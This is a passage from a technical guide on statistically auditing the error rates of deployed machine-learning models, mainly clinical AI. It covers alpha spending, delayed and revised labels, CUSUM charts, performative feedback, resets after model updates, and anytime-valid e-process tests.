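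Other recent uses of alpha spending in machine learning are in experiments, not audits. *Asymptotic Theory and Sequential Testing for Adaptive Bandits* (2026) uses an O'Brien–Fleming-like function for experiments that assign more participants to the better option as results come in. In *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wan, Liu and colleagues tried a similar function on past experiments at Amazon, with weekly looks for up to four weeks. It stopped only 1.94% of them early, reducing the average duration from 4 weeks to 3.97.

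Wan and colleagues conclude that such methods are too conservative for their purpose. That may be right for online shops, where each experiment delays the next and most show no clear effect. The result is expected of a function that spends most of its alpha near the end and, without an acceptance limit, provides no way to stop an experiment that shows no effect.

### Labels that arrive late

Label delays varied widely across the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed. Labels for a model that predicts deterioration on the ward usually arrived within 24 to 72 hours. They took 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, 7 to 30 days for a model that predicts bad outcomes from scans, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic tool. If the organisation in the running example audited the diagnostic tool, its look at the end of May would have few labels for May and an incomplete set for April.

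A spending function easily accommodates a smaller sample. The information fraction is based on the number of labels received rather than outputs drawn, so late labels only delay the release of alpha. However, the first labels to arrive may not be typical. When a model predicts whether a patient will have a complication within 30 days, a complication can confirm or refute the prediction the next day, but its absence is certain only after the 30 days have passed.

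Suppose five of May's 100 outputs are wrong, and by the end of the month the auditor has labels for four of those and for 38 of the 95 correct ones. The apparent error rate is 4 in 42, or 9.5%, although the true rate is 5%. No stopping boundary protects against this bias, because the test assumes that the available labels are a random sample.

The safest rule is to include an output only once enough time has passed for every output from that date to have a label. With an eight-week delay, the look at the end of May would cover outputs up to the end of March. The delay matters most when a model suddenly breaks, and signals that need no labels then give a better first warning. Kopanitsa treats label delay as a governance failure in itself, because the models keep running while staff wait for evidence. In his data, missing inputs and slow data feeds were visible before or alongside the decline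 in performance.

When an error count crosses the boundary while labels are outstanding, the organisation may prefer to wait rather than act. *Interim Analysis* describes a way to recover the alpha spent on earlier looks if it does. The auditor ignores the earlier boundaries and gives the next look all the alpha released by then. If the September count crossed its limit and the organisation decided to continue, the December limit would be 75 errors, the same as for a single look. This does not raise the false-alarm rate, because the original rule already counted such a year as an alarm.

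### Labels that change after a look

Standard alpha spending also assumes that the data from earlier looks stay the same. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, call this the *anchoring assumption*. They work on vaccine safety, where analysts monitor insurance claims and health records for side effects. Those records change when a first diagnosis turns out to be wrong or a later check removes an event.

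They illustrate the damage with a test that has two looks and an overall alpha of 5%. The test compares adverse events in the four weeks after a vaccination, the risk window, with those in the following eight weeks. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk window. At the first look there are four events, and the test raises the alarm only if all four are in the risk window. A harmless vaccine would produce that result with probability (1/3)⁴, or 0.012, which is within the 0.025 allowed for this look. At the second look there are three more events, and the test raises the alarm if at least five of the seven are in the risk window. The overall false-alarm rate is then 4.9%.

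Suppose all four early events appear in the risk window and trigger the alarm, but one is later found to belong in the comparison period. The true count was three out of four, and the probability of three or more is 0.111. Justifying the alarm would therefore have required nine times the alpha the analysts thought they had spent, and more than twice the alpha allowed for the whole test.

This figure is a worst case because it is the false-alarm rate of a test that always counts one event too many, whereas real mistakes happen only sometimes. The sample is also tiny, so a single event is a quarter of the data. But early looks always have small samples and the least time for corrections.

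In Silva and Maro's remedy, *robust alpha spending*, the analyst decides in advance how many counting errors of each kind the test should tolerate: events that were not real, events that were missed, and events in the wrong group in either direction. The software then finds limits that keep the false-alarm probability below the spending function at every look, even if the errors reach these allowances. It also extends the maximum sample so that the test keeps its planned power. When the only concern is events in the wrong group, the new limit is nearly always the ordinary limit plus the allowance. In one example, an allowance of two raises the limit after 20 events from 16 to 18, and the limit after 120 events from 72 to 74.

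Simulations tested the rule with an alpha of 5% and 1,000 runs for each combination. The table shows the false-alarm rate when an event is equally likely to fall in either group. A surplus of two, for example, means the count in the vaccinated group was two too high.

| Actual surplus | No allowance | Allowance of 1 | Allowance of 2 | Allowance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
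| 1 | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 4.1% |

With 1,000 runs, differences of about a percentage point can be chance, but the rule clearly works when the allowance is at least as large as the actual surplus and fails when it is smaller. The allowance also delays detection. With no counting errors, an ordinary test needed about 53 events on average to detect a doubled risk, and a test with an allowance of three needed 78. The delay was much shorter in designs that compare a vaccinated group with a historical rate, where each unit of allowance added two or three events.

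The allowance applies to the *net* error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. In a simulated series of 120 events, each with a 10% chance of misclassification, nine were misclassified but the net error never exceeded two.

### Revised labels in an audit

Silva and Maro built their method for vaccine surveillance, and their simulations do not cover a model with a 5% error rate. The main idea carries over easily because an audit also counts two kinds of events, right and wrong answers. If the organisation expects reviewers' revisions to lower the error count by at most two, it can add two to every limit, which makes the limits in the three-look plan 46, 61 and 78. If no revisions happen, the power against a 7% error rate falls by about six percentage points, and recovering it would take roughly 190 more labels a year.

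The size of the allowance does not carry over to model audits. In the vaccine simulations the two groups are equally likely, so random misclassification tends to cancel. An audit of 1,200 outputs has about 60 errors and 1,140 correct answers. If 1% of all labels flip at random, about 11 correct answers become errors and fewer than one error becomes a correct answer. If a senior reviewer rechecks only the outputs marked as errors, which is a common way to save work, revisions can only lower the error count. The organisation has to learn from its own records which pattern applies. Silva and Maro suggest extracting the same test dataset each time the source updates and measuring how much it changes. An auditor could save January's labels and compare them with the labels for the same outputs in April.

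Many surveillance teams use a simpler method and *freeze* the data. They lock each portion when they first analyse it and keep using it even if someone later finds a mistake. Others correct the data and restart the spending plan as if they had spent no alpha. Silva and Maro consider neither approach satisfactory. Restarting is the worse of the two, since an audit that restarts in July with a new alpha of 2.5% can have a false-alarm rate of nearly 5% over the year.

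Freezing the labels preserves the calculation, because each look builds on the same data that the previous one used. But the audit then tests the error rate according to the first version of the labels. If reviewers eventually overturn one in ten of the errors they first record, a model with a true error rate of 5% will show about 5.6% in the frozen data and will reach the December limit of 76 errors about 13% of the time. Freezing is reasonable only if early labels are right on average.

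An audit should keep a frozen, dated copy of the labels used at each look, so that anyone can reconstruct the decision, but it should run the next look on the corrected labels, with an allowance for revisions still to come. If a later correction pushes June's count over June's limit, that does not count as an alarm. The audit should carry the corrected total into the next look and apply that look's limit.

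An alarm is also more convincing when the error count is well over the limit. If a model has exactly 59 errors in September, when the limit is 59, a reviewer can bring the count below the limit by overturning one label. If it has 50 errors in 500 outputs by the end of May, when the O'Brien–Fleming limit is 41, reviewers would have to overturn ten.

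## Models whose performance changes during the audit

So far, a failing model in the running example has had a 7% error rate all year. A model that fails partway through the year is harder to catch, because the good months before the failure stay in the total.

Suppose the true error rate is 5% from January to August and 9% from September. The auditor would expect 40 errors in the first eight months and 36 in the last four, for a total of 76. This is 16 more than expected from a model that stays at the 5% limit. It just reaches the O'Brien–Fleming limit for December, but is one short of the stricter version based on exact probabilities and four short of Pocock's limit of 80. Because the actual count varies by chance, the exact O'Brien–Fleming plan would catch this failure in slightly less than half of years, and Pocock's rule in just over a third.

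The failure is even harder to detect if the model starts out better. If the error rate is 3% through August and 9% afterwards, the expected total is 24 + 36 = 60 errors, the same as for a model that stays at 5% all year. The O'Brien–Fleming plan would raise an alarm in only about 2% of such years. In a sense the lack of an alarm is correct, because the average error rate for the year was 5%. But people who used the model in December got wrong answers nearly twice as often as the organisation tolerates.

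An auditor who looked only at the last four months would detect the failure, since 36 errors in 400 outputs is about 3.7 standard errors above the limit. But nobody knows in advance when a failure will begin, and an auditor who searches past results for the worst stretch will find bad stretches even in good models. The auditor needs a method that searches for a recent change and sets the alarm limit to account for that search.

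### The cumulative-sum chart

The usual method is the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in 1954. The auditor keeps a running score that rises with every error and falls slightly with every correct output, but never drops below zero. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a fixed limit.

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the formula for outcomes that are either right or wrong:

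Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Here Cₜ is the score after output t, and Wₜ is the number of points for that output. The points depend on the acceptable error rate, p₀, and the rate to detect, p₁. Wₜ is ln(p₁/p₀) for an error and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), a negative number, for a correct output. In both cases, it is the logarithm of how many times as likely the output is at p₁ as at p₀. With rates of 5% and 7%, an error is 1.4 times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 1.4, or 0.336, and a correct output subtracts 0.021.

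Dividing all the points by 0.358 makes them easier to use without changing when the alarm goes off, provided the limit is divided too. An error then adds about 0.94 and a correct output subtracts about 0.06. Over a month of 100 outputs, this amounts to adding the number of errors and subtracting six. An auditor who updates the score once a month therefore needs only three steps:

1. Add the month's errors to the previous score and subtract six.
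2. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
3. Raise the alarm if the score is 11 or more.

The next table applies this to an invented year with 40 errors by the end of August and 36 afterwards.

| Month | Errors | Total above expectation | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| February | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| March | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| April | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| May | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| June | 6 | 0 | 0 |
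| July | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| August | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| October | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| November | 9 | 14 | 11 (alarm) |
| December | 7 | 16 | 12 |

The CUSUM raises the alarm in November. The yearly total never reaches Pocock's limit or the exact O'Brien–Fleming margin of 17 errors above expectation.

Resetting the score at zero keeps good months from building up a credit that would offset later errors. A model at the 5% limit loses one point a month on average, so without the reset its score would be around −8 by the end of August, and a model with a 3% error rate would be at −24. Later errors would first have to make up that deficit. *Severe head injury in children*, which used the same kind of chart to compare death rates in intensive care, calls the deficit "accumulated credit".

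### Setting the alarm limit

The CUSUM limit has no simple formula, so Hubig and colleagues find it by simulation. They generate many series in which performance is acceptable, record the highest score in each, and set the limit so that only the permitted share of series reaches it. In the running example, a limit of 11 gives a false alarm in about 2.0% of years when the true error rate is exactly 5%. A limit of 10 would give about 3%, which is more than the organisation allows. An auditor who updates the score after every output needs a separate simulation, because resets within a month can make the score higher.

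The following table gives the approximate chance of an alarm by the end of December for the CUSUM and two rules from earlier sections.

| True error rate | O'Brien–Fleming, 17 above expectation | CUSUM, limit of 11 | 13 errors in any one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% all year | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 7% all year | 81% | 72% | 24% |
| 5% to August, then 9% | 48% | 69% | 39% |
| 3% to August, then 9% | 2% | 62% | 38% |

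The O'Brien–Fleming plan is better than the CUSUM at detecting a model that has been slightly bad all year, because it uses all the data, but the CUSUM is better when the failure starts late. The CUSUM also beats the rule that judges each month separately, because it adds up several moderately bad months.

A group-sequential test can be used to judge performance over a set period, such as whether the supplier kept the error rate within 5% this year, which suits a contract or an annual report. A CUSUM is better for noticing quickly that something has gone wrong, so that someone can fix it. Hubig and colleagues wanted this faster detection for hospitals in Bavaria, where authorities compare yearly averages with national targets and may not intervene until a year and a half after the event.

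An organisation can run both on the same labels, but either can then raise a false alarm. With the limits in the table, the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.4%. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 2.5%, the organisation could design each for 1.25%.

### Average run length

A CUSUM has no natural end, so engineers usually judge it by its *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* distinguishes the in-control run length, which applies while performance is acceptable, from the out-of-control run length, which applies after performance has worsened. Raising the limit lengthens both, which is good in control, where every alarm is false, but bad out of control, where the alarm should come quickly.

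In the running example, the in-control run length is about 370 months, or roughly 30 years. If the error rate jumps to 9% when the score is zero, the average time to an alarm is between four and five months. For a jump to 7%, it is about ten months.

An overall alpha limits the chance of *any* false alarm during a stated period, while an average run length is the average time until a false alarm. If that average is 370 months, nearly two-thirds of false alarms would come sooner. The chance of a false alarm is about 2% in the first year and about 27% in the first ten, and it keeps rising towards 100%. A test with an alpha of 2.5%, repeated every year, would also raise false alarms in the long run, about once in 40 years on average.

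The average can also hide how false alarms are distributed. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing for clinical risk models, ran a CUSUM 48 times on data for 16 diseases, with 12 monitored periods before a simulated change in each run. The lowest limit gave 59 false alarms, an average of one per ten periods. If false alarms had been equally likely in every period, about 70% of the runs would have had at least one. Only 11 of the 48 did, so most users would have seen none and a few would have seen several. Doubling the limit cut the false alarms to 11, and the CUSUM still detected the change in 38 runs, down from 41.

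Hubig and colleagues point out that a few very long runs raise the average run length, so clinicians find it hard to choose a suitable average. They instead set the probability of a false alarm within a year, and an annual audit can do the same. With that probability set at 5%, 34 of 261 charts of Bavarian hospitals' performance in 2017 raised an alarm. About 13 alarms would be expected by chance if every hospital had been performing normally, so many of the 34 were probably real, but nobody could tell which from the charts alone.

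### Trials of the CUSUM on medical AI

In 2024, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration and its academic partners measured the trade-off between speed and false alarms in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They simulated a daily performance score that averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then dropped to 0.83, repeating the simulation 1,000 times for each setting. Each day the chart adds to its total how far performance falls below its normal average, less a margin called the *reference value*. In the running example the margin is one error a month, because the auditor subtracts six errors when five are expected. The table gives the reference value and the limit in standard deviations.

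| Limit | Reference value | Average delay in detecting the drop | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The long delays in the last two rows come largely from the choice of reference value. The usual choice is half the change that the auditor wants to detect, which would be 0.3 here because the drop was 0.6 standard deviations. With a reference value of 1, the score tends to fall even after the model has got worse, so the chart signals only after a run of unusually bad days. A standard approximation suggests that a reference value of 0.3, with the limit raised to keep 8,197 days between false alarms, would have cut the delay from 184 days to about 40.

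Prathapan and colleagues then repeated the test with a small classifier, using the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones. The delays were similar, but in three of the four settings false alarms were about 2.5 to 8 times as frequent as with the simulated scores. A limit that works for normally distributed data can therefore give many more false alarms with a real performance measure.

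Their last test used mammograms from 12,800 patients without cancer. The team ran a prize-winning cancer-detection model on 100 examinations a day for 60 days, then for another 60 days with a noise-reducing filter applied to the images. The filter raised the model's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly classified as cancer-free, from 83.7% to 87.6%. With a limit of 5 and a reference value of 0.5, the chart detected the change within about four days on average, and false alarms were about 990 days apart.

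The four days covered about 400 examinations with known answers, which would take the organisation in the running example four months to collect. The change was also an improvement in specificity, and a test on healthy patients can't show whether the filter made the model miss more cancers. Prathapan and colleagues add that a hospital needs an initial period of stable performance to estimate the normal average and variation. An audit against a fixed limit, such as 5%, doesn't need to estimate the average first.

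Two years later, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried CUSUM charts on two commercial products for reading chest X-rays. They ran the products on stored images from two NHS trusts, 898 from one and 564 from the other. Each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary results. The team had no reference labels, so the charts compared how often each product reported a given finding with the rate expected for the patients' age and sex. They looked for a doubling or halving of the odds, and simulated 5,000 series for each finding to set limits with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

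Four charts signalled a change. One product reported more cases of a type of lung opacity than expected, and fewer of two findings in the aorta. The other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If the two products had 40 findings between them, each monitored for both increases and decreases, the charts would produce four false alarms on average. Without labels, the team also could not tell whether a change in the rate of findings meant more mistakes.

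These results cover only one trust because the monitoring platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team extracted the other trust's data too late. To investigate an alarm, an auditor needs to keep the outputs and labels for at least as long as the audit lasts.

The study also tracked whether doctors and radiographers came to accept the products' answers more readily. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 images over ten sessions. At one trust, no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limit, but a statistical model of all four readers showed agreement rising from about 70% to 83%, because pooling them made a small shared trend visible. The study again had no reference answers, so it could not show whether the readers were becoming too trusting or had learned when the product was right.

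### Slow declines and harmless changes

The simulations above all used sudden changes, but deployed models may get worse gradually. All four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed got worse gradually over 18 to 24 months, during which each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. For the system that predicts deterioration on the ward, the area under the ROC curve was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that.

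The predicted risks became unreliable sooner. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For the same system, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A model can therefore still rank patients well while giving misleading risks, and auditors who check only its yes-or-no answers may not notice until some of those risks cross the threshold for a warning. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a CUSUM designed to detect this kind of error and applies it to image classification.

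A yearly total is better for detecting a slow decline in performance than a late, sudden one. If the error rate in the running example rose evenly from 5% in January to 9% in December, the expected total would be 84, the same as for a model at 7% all year. The O'Brien–Fleming plan would detect this decline about four times in five. The CUSUM would also usually raise an alarm, because its score would begin to climb in April, when the error rate passed 6%.

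Some changes are too small to matter. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) argued that, with enough data, a test will detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.9%, although retraining the model could cost far more than the extra mistakes. He proposed setting a tolerated deviation in advance. His method estimates the model's current accuracy, giving most weight to recent results, and raises the alarm only when the deviation clearly exceeds the tolerance. In the running example, the 5% limit serves as a tolerance, because a model whose error rate rises from 3% to 4.5% has changed but is still within the limit.

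The proof behind Heinrichs's method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that there is a lot of data. He reports that the method also works reasonably well after sudden changes. With 100 labels a month, an auditor is much more likely to miss an important change than to flag an unimportant one.

### Models that change the outcomes they predict

An apparent decline in performance may also mean that the model is working, because a correct warning can look like an error when treatment succeeds. Researchers call this effect *performativity*, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success".

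Suppose a model gives warnings for ten patients in every 100. Eight of the warnings are correct and two are false, and the model misses three other patients who become ill, so its error rate is 5%. Doctors then start to trust it, and early treatment prevents four of the eight illnesses. If the auditor uses the recorded outcomes as labels, those four correct warnings count as errors and the error rate rises to 9%. This is the same increase as in the late-failure example, so the CUSUM would not distinguish between the two cases.

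Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, proposed looking only at patients who received standard care, since the model's warnings had not changed their treatment. These patients mostly had low predicted risks, so their overall error rate would not represent all patients, and the team instead compared patients with similar predictions. If the model is still accurate, about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the outcome, regardless of how many other patients were treated.

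This works if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The auditor can relax this condition by also comparing patients who are similar in other recorded ways. The second is that any difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant over time. The data can't prove either condition. A doctor who treats a patient for looking unwell, when the records don't show it, would violate the first.

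Feng and colleagues combined this comparison with a CUSUM whose limits follow an alpha-spending function. In simulations with a 10% false-alarm rate, their method generally detected failures more slowly when doctors trusted the model more. High trust leaves few untreated patients with high predicted risks, the group for which the simulated model failed most badly. An alternative that gave more weight to the rare untreated cases detected no failures at the highest level of trust.

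They also tested the method on 2,434 surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from January 2018 to May 2019. They then left the model unchanged and used the next 200 patients as a baseline. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were.

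The test shows that the method can run on real records, but it is weak evidence that the alarm was correct, because the team had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and nobody knows the true date of any decline. In a second test, the team retrained the model continually and detected no decline. The model's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This second test began in October 2020, so it doesn't show that retraining would have prevented the earlier alarm.

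In their readmission study, Feng and colleagues compared six CUSUM methods with one that ignored the effect of treatment. That method was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for everyone, partly because treatment had already made the model look bad. In some other situations it was among the slowest, so an organisation can't assume that ignoring treatment will always make monitoring more cautious.

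In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object that the CUSUM works least well when doctors trust the model, which is also when the recorded outcomes are most misleading, and that it shows only that performance has changed, not by how much. In their simulations of an unchanged model, effective treatment that reached an extra 16% of patients made sensitivity, the share of cases the model catches, look about 40% lower than it was. It made the share of warnings that were correct look about 65% lower.

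They correct the figures by estimating how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and adding those cases back. In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. But the correction needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and assumes that doctors respond only to the model's warnings. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) starts with the simpler question of whether the predictions affect outcomes at all, and suggests setting aside some cases at regular intervals to test this.

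An auditor can often avoid the problem by choosing a label that is settled before anyone acts on the model's output. For example, a doctor's treatment doesn't change what an earlier X-ray shows, so an independent expert can still judge whether the model read it correctly. Auditors don't have this option when a model predicts a future event, because people can act on the prediction before the outcome is settled.

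### Starting again after an update

When a supplier installs a new version of the model, the labels collected so far describe the old one. Suppose the old version has made 55 errors by the end of August, 15 more than expected, and the new version has a true error rate of 5%. If the auditor keeps adding to the same total, the new version will set off the alarm as soon as it makes two more errors than expected, which would happen by chance in about half of such years. If the old version made fewer errors than expected, the combined total can instead hide a high error rate in the new one.

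The auditor should therefore start a new test for the new version, with the count or CUSUM score reset to zero. If the jump to 9% in September came with an announced update, a single test of the last four months would have a limit of 29 errors in 400 outputs and would detect the failure about 90% of the time, compared with 48% under the yearly plan. To do this, the organisation has to record which version produced each output and require the supplier to announce updates.

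The old labels still belong in any assessment of the service as a whole, because users received the answers that were labelled. The auditor may also be able to run the new version on the same inputs and compare its answers with the existing labels, as long as the supplier did not use those labels for training. This gives an early estimate with little extra work, but the auditor still needs new outputs to find problems that appear only in live use.

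Each new test also adds its own chance of a false alarm. An organisation that receives quarterly updates and tests each version at an alpha of 2.5% has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when every version is exactly at the limit. With monthly updates, the chance is 26%, the same as for twelve separate monthly audits.

That is acceptable if the organisation promised a 2.5% false-alarm rate for each version. If it promised 2.5% for the whole year, it has to divide that 2.5% among the versions, which gives each of four versions about 0.6%. With only 300 labels per version, the chance of detecting a 7% error rate would then fall from about 36% to 21%. Frequent updates leave too few labels to judge each version well, however alpha is divided.

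Restarting is harder to justify when the model hasn't changed. Hubig and colleagues reset each hospital's score to zero after an alarm to see how often alarms occurred, but they note that this is appropriate only if someone has investigated and fixed the problem. Seven hospitals had more than one alarm for the same measure, possibly because the problem persisted. An auditor who isn't sure the problem was fixed can restart the score partway to the limit instead of at zero. In the running example, if the model still had a 9% error rate, its score would typically take about four months to climb from zero to 11, but only two from five.

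The auditor should also keep the original standard. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* notes that monitoring often restarts after an alarm with a new model of normal performance. That makes sense when the aim is to detect the next change in survival in a disease registry. In an audit, however, treating the latest error rate of 9% as normal would stop the chart from raising an alarm about the failure it had just found.

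When a model is retrained continually, there is no clear date on which to restart the audit. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, retraining quickly corrected a small decline in performance and delayed the alarm, but corrected a large one slowly. The organisation can treat such a model as a single service and compare its outputs with the same 5% limit throughout, but the audit then has no obvious end.

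## Audits with no planned end

If an organisation starts a new test every January with an alpha of 2.5%, and the model stays exactly at its limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 12% over five years (1 − 0.975⁵) and 22% over ten. A spending function can't prevent this, because it needs a planned maximum and the organisation may not know how long the model will stay in use. The organisation could instead spread a single alpha of 2.5% over all future years by giving each year half of what is left, so that the yearly amounts (1.25%, 0.63%, 0.31% and so on) never add up to more than 2.5%. But by the fifth year the test would have an alpha of 0.08% and a limit of 86 errors, and would detect a 7% error rate only 43% of the time.

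An *anytime-valid test* needs no maximum number of looks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the probability of ever raising a false alarm to be at most alpha. Tests usually meet this requirement with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the audit stops.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-process for the running example weighs each output as the CUSUM does, by how many times as likely it is at an error rate of 7% as at 5%, but it takes no logarithms and never resets. The auditor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 for each error and by 0.93/0.95, or about 0.979, for each correct output. After x errors in n outputs, the evidence is:

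E = 1.4^x × (0.93/0.95)^(n − x)

The alarm goes off when E reaches 1/alpha, which is 40.

Sokolova and Sokolov explain e-processes as bets against the null hypothesis. Here the auditor starts with £1 and, before each output, bets 2.1% of the current money that the output will be wrong. The odds are 19 to 1, which is fair if the error rate is 5%. A win increases the money by 40%, and a loss reduces it by 2.1%. The more the money grows, the stronger the evidence against the null hypothesis, because a fair game is unlikely to turn £1 into £40.

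The alarm goes off when the number of errors reaches 10.3 plus 5.95 for every 100 outputs. The table compares this threshold with the group-sequential limits for monthly looks.

| End of month | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | 21 | 17 |
| March | 25 | 31 | 29 |
| May | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| June | 44 | 46 | 46 |
| September | 62 | 61 | 64 |
| December | 80 | 76 | 82 |

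A model with 50 errors in 500 outputs by the end of May would have an evidence value of about 1,400. If the errors had arrived evenly, the value would have passed 40 in mid-March.

### Ville's inequality

The false-alarm guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 = 1, so the evidence neither grows nor shrinks on average. At a lower error rate the average multiplier is below 1. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

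1. Suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the evidence reaches 40, and keeps whatever it is then worth.
2. Every bet was fair or unfavourable, so the expected evidence after any number of outputs N is still at most 1.
3. Let P be the probability that the evidence has reached 40 by then. Those cases alone contribute at least 40P to the expected value, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So 40P is at most 1, and P is at most 2.5%.
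4. This is true for every N, however large, so it is also true of an audit that never ends.

The proof doesn't use the normal approximation, so the January limit needs no correction for its small sample. In the running example, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is actually about 2.2%, because the error that triggers the alarm usually takes the evidence somewhat past 40. The chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 1.6%.

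The proof assumes that each new output has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, given everything the auditor has already seen. Two scans from the same patient can break this assumption, as they can for the other tests. The null hypothesis is stricter than a limit on the yearly average. A model with a 3% error rate through August and 9% afterwards averages 5% over the year, but it violates the null hypothesis from September, so an alarm from then on is correct.

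### How long a failure takes to detect

At an error rate of 7%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.07 × ln 1.4 + 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.95), or 0.00377, per output. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 40, or 3.69. Dividing 3.69 by 0.00377 gives a wait of about 980 outputs, or nearly ten months. Sokolova and Sokolov use the same approximation to plan clinical trials.

That is an average, and many audits take longer. If the auditor updates the evidence after every output, the alarm has about a 72% chance of going off within the first 1,200 outputs. A single test in December has about 85% power, or 83% with the stricter limit of 76 errors that keeps its exact false-alarm rate below 2.5%. The organisation would need about 1,700 labels to reach 85% power with the e-process. A model with 76 errors in 1,200 outputs would fail the December test, but the evidence against it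 would be only about 5.

The bet also has to suit the failure. The next table gives the approximate average number of outputs before an alarm.

| True error rate | Bet designed for 7% | Bet designed for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 19,700 | 3,700 |
| 7% | 980 | 980 |
| 8% | 500 | 460 |
| 10% | 250 | 180 |
| 15% | 110 | 50 |

When a model's error rate is below 5.95%, the evidence from a bet tuned to a 7% error rate shrinks on average, so a model with a 5.5% error rate might never trigger an alarm. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial, the best stake gave 72% power, while a stake about a third as large gave 12%. The false-alarm guarantee held in both cases, so an auditor could not detect a badly chosen bet from the false-alarm rate.

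An auditor who doesn't know how large a failure to expect can divide the £1 among several bets, because the average of several e-processes is itself an e-process. With equal shares on 6%, 7%, 10% and 15%, the alarm goes off by the time any one bet has multiplied its share by 160. At a true rate of 7% that takes about 1,350 outputs on average, instead of 980, but the combination is much better at finding smaller and larger failures.

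### Good years that hide a later failure

Because the e-process never resets, a long run of good results delays the alarm if the model later gets worse. After a year at a 5% error rate, the evidence has typically fallen to about a sixtieth of its starting value. If the error rate jumps to 9% after four such years, the alarm would take about 1,830 more outputs to trigger, which is a year and a half of labels. An e-process started on the day of the jump would take about 340.

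The organisation can again divide its stake, this time among starting dates. It could put half of the £1 on a bet that starts in the first year, a sixth on one that starts in the second, and a twelfth, a twentieth and a thirtieth on bets that start in the next three. These shares, 1/(k(k + 1)) for year k, never add up to more than 1 however long the audit continues, so the total is still an e-process and the alarm stays at 40. To reach 40 on its own, the bet that starts in year five has to grow 1,200-fold, which takes about 650 outputs at a 9% error rate. That is slower than a fresh start but nearly three times as fast as the single bet.

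Farran's *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) also uses a mixture to detect changes that begin at an unknown time. His monitor checks whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate. On a simulated benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took substantially longer to detect them when the drift was local.

A lifetime guarantee against false alarms delays detection somewhat, because the allowance for false alarms has to cover every year in which a failure might begin. An organisation that can accept a false alarm every 30 years or so would find late failures sooner with a CUSUM.

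### Passing a good model early

An e-process can also provide evidence that a model is acceptable. If the true error rate is 7% or more, 1/E has an expected value of at most 1, so 1/E is an e-process for testing the hypothesis that the rate is that high. By Ville's inequality, if the error rate is 7%, the chance that E ever falls to 0.15 is at most 15%. The organisation can therefore raise the alarm if E reaches 40 and pass the model if E falls to 0.15.

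This is a version of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's approximate bounds for these error rates are slightly less strict, at 34 and 0.154, because an audit that stops when it passes a model can't raise a false alarm later. An auditor who uses 34 but continues after reaching the lower bound can't rely on the 2.5% false-alarm rate.

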